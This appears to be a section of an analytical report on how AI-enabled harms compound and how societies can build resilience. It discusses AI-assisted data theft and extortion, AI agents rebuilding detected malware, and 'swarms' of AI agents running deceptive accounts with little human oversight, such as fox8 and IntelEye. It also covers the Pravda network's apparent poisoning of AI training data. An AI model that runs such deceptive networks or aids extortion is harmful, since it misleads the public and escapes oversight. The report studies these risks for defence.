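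This is a clear example of one harm making another worse. Blackmailers need secrets to threaten to publish, and a huge collection of stolen files is hard to sell if nobody has time to read it. AI helped at each stage, so its effects could multiply. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of breaking into a target, a 10% chance of finding something damaging there, and a 10% chance of getting paid for it. The chance of a payout is 0.1%. If AI doubles the chance of success at one stage, the chance of a payout rises to 0.2%, but if AI doubles it at all three, the chance of a payout rises eightfold to 0.8%. A defence that halves the chance of success at any one stage also halves the chance of a payout.

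The case shows that one person with an AI agent could do work that would normally take a team with several kinds of expertise. It doesn't show that AI has multiplied the profits from extortion. Criminals combined theft with blackmail long before language models, and Anthropic neither reported how many victims paid nor compared the personalised notes with ordinary ones.

The link was even more direct in a later case, where one break-in gave the attackers the AI they used in the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a group of extortionists had stolen one victim's digital keys to AI models. The group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain.

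The same report gives some evidence of strained defences. When a security company updates its software to detect a malicious program, attackers normally have to spend time replacing it. The Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild malware that had been detected, which shifted the work back to the defenders. Other defenders may also benefit less from each update, but Anthropic did not measure how much slower or less effective their work became.

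Incident records can hide these links, as the MIT catalogue does. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the August 2025 case only under malicious actors and misuse, although the theft of private data made the later threats possible.

### What is known about AI swarms

An AI swarm would combine disinformation, persuasion and coordination between agents. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal with varied messages, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

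Their main fear is false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If one operator runs a thousand accounts, a reader may mistake one opinion for a thousand. The agents could strengthen this impression by joining communities with different politics and appearing to agree across party lines.

Swarms could also turn disinformation into ordinary misinformation. If an operator fills the internet with false stories, developers may train new models on them, and those models may repeat the stories to people who never saw the original campaign. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network seems designed for this. It copies articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and get few human visitors, so its main target is probably the programs that collect text for AI companies. This is good evidence of what the operators intend, but not of how much they have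 changed any model.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present these dangers as conditional, and their historical example gives another reason for caution. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The *Science* paper suggests that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of such human-run campaigns, but it would help less if the main problem was that few people wanted the material.

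Some evidence suggests that automated accounts can reach a wider audience. Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), by a member of the same team, describes "fox8", a network of more than a thousand accounts found on X in 2023 that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. The accounts talked to one another and to real people, which misled X's recommendation system into showing their posts more widely, and they gained many followers. The researchers' detection software could not tell the accounts from humans. The researchers found the network only because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals to write harmful content.

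Newer cases come closer to a swarm. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open models to run thousands of automated accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*. One of them, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, bought about 10,000 accounts and used agents based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to operate about 1,000 of them in arguments over Israel's elections, according to ynet's *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*. IntelEye's co-founder said the model had chosen the topics and written the posts without direct human involvement. He called the project defensive research and denied running an influence campaign.

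The IntelEye accounts meet part of the *Science* paper's definition, since they worked on several platforms with little oversight. Some supported Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, so it is less clear that they had a common political goal. It is also less clear that they remembered earlier conversations and adapted to them. Meta said its automatic systems had removed most of the accounts. Modern swarms can therefore sometimes be detected, though this evidence leaves out any that Meta failed to find.

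In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) still saw no clear evidence in October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people providing local knowledge and credibility while AI translates and produces content in volume. The larger of the two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, the one involving the Russian think tank and its unwitting employees, fits that description.

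Their work on Mali and Ethiopia also shows why the same swarm might do more damage in some places than in others. Only 36% of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those online include many journalists, officials and politicians, and radio programmes may repeat what they see. A correction posted online may never reach the listeners. Fact-checkers in both countries already face pressure to avoid sensitive political claims, which weakens their ability to respond, and a swarm would give them more to check. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues present this as a risk to study, since nobody has yet measured it.

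Even a real swarm might not change many minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that their effect on public opinion is still in question. The persuasion experiments tested long conversations with willing participants, not posts from strangers.

### The case for resilience

Like harms, defences can combine. In the earlier example, a break-in and a fraud each had a 10% chance, and a break-in raised the chance of fraud to 30%. Suppose a company adopts better logins that halve all three figures. The chance of both harms falls by three-quarters, from 3% to 0.75% (0.05 × 0.15). If either harm alone costs $1 million and both together cost $10 million, the average yearly loss falls from $460,000 to $165,000. If the company only stopped break-ins from making fraud more likely, the loss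 would fall to $280,000.

Many defences work against more than one danger. Backups help recover files lost to ransomware, an employee's mistake or a faulty AI agent. But they would have done little for the victims in the August 2025 case, because the criminal threatened to publish their data instead of locking it. Resilience therefore also requires limiting what an intruder can find.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a commentary on research by Bernardi and others, describes three kinds of adaptation: avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against those that occur, and remedying the damage afterwards. An electricity company that knows how to restart its grid from nothing can recover from a blackout whether it was caused by an AI attack, a human attack or a storm. A country prepared to rerun an election has a remedy if deception corrupts the first vote. These measures matter more as powerful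 models become cheaper and harder for a few companies to control.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that making AI systems behave well is only one of several defences, and that resilience is the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They regard institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform.

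In the MISTER scenario, the world has handed over much of its economy and infrastructure to AI by 2040. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that economic and social change on that scale takes decades, because companies adopt new methods slowly even after the technology works. This challenges the scenario's timing in particular. Slow adoption also gives societies time to notice small failures and fix them before they spread.

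The argument is weaker for crime and propaganda, because attackers can adopt new models faster than many institutions can. Slow institutions can therefore delay harms that depend on official adoption but worsen those that don't. This is consistent with the views of Kapoor and colleagues, who want institutions to change faster and expect powerful models to remain widely available.

People may also protect themselves from one risk in ways that make another worse. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that users who no longer trust public platforms may move to smaller private groups or rely more on professional news. Private groups can be safer and more civil, but their members may hear fewer opposing views. General suspicion can make people harder to fool, but it also strengthens the liar's dividend (the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake) and can make it harder for a society to agree on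 what happened.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Kasirzadeh fears that AI will gradually use up society's ability to recover, and Kapoor and colleagues want to strengthen that ability. They differ mainly over which is likely to happen faster.

### What observations would distinguish the views?

Catastrophes are too rare to be a good test of whether risks compound. Suppose researchers followed 100 similar companies for a year, each with a 10% chance of a break-in and a 10% chance of fraud. If the harms were independent, one company on average would suffer both. The link described above would raise that average to three, but even without it, there would be about an 8% chance that three or more companies suffered both. Researchers therefore need data on many small, frequent harms to learn much about how harms interact.

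Recovery time would be the most useful thing to measure. As AI harms become more common, hospitals, banks and local governments should take longer to recover from shocks of the same size if those harms are weakening society's defences, and no longer than before if societies are adapting. Ecologists use a similar test, because a system close to a tipping point often recovers slowly from small disturbances. A rise in the number of attacks would not show which is happening, since a society can face more attacks and also get better at dealing with them.

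Researchers could test whether one harm contributes to another, or whether both share a cause, by reducing one and seeing whether the other falls. Suppose a group of hospitals adopts phishing-proof logins and break-ins to their systems fall. If the break-ins were contributing to fraud against patients, that fraud should also fall compared with fraud at similar hospitals that had not yet changed their logins. If both harms came only from the wider availability of AI, fraud would continue at much the same rate. To test whether one harm strains the defences against another, researchers could check whether police or bank staff take longer over ordinary fraud cases in weeks with unusually many cyberattacks.

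Researchers need to measure what effect swarms have, as well as whether they exist. With users' consent, they could show some people posts from accounts that coordinate and adapt, and show others the same number of posts from accounts that do neither. If the first group became more likely to think that most people held a view, and then more likely to adopt it, the experiment would support the fear that swarms can create a false consensus. Researchers would also need data from the platforms to find out whether this happens outside an experiment, but X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, soon after the discovery of fox8.
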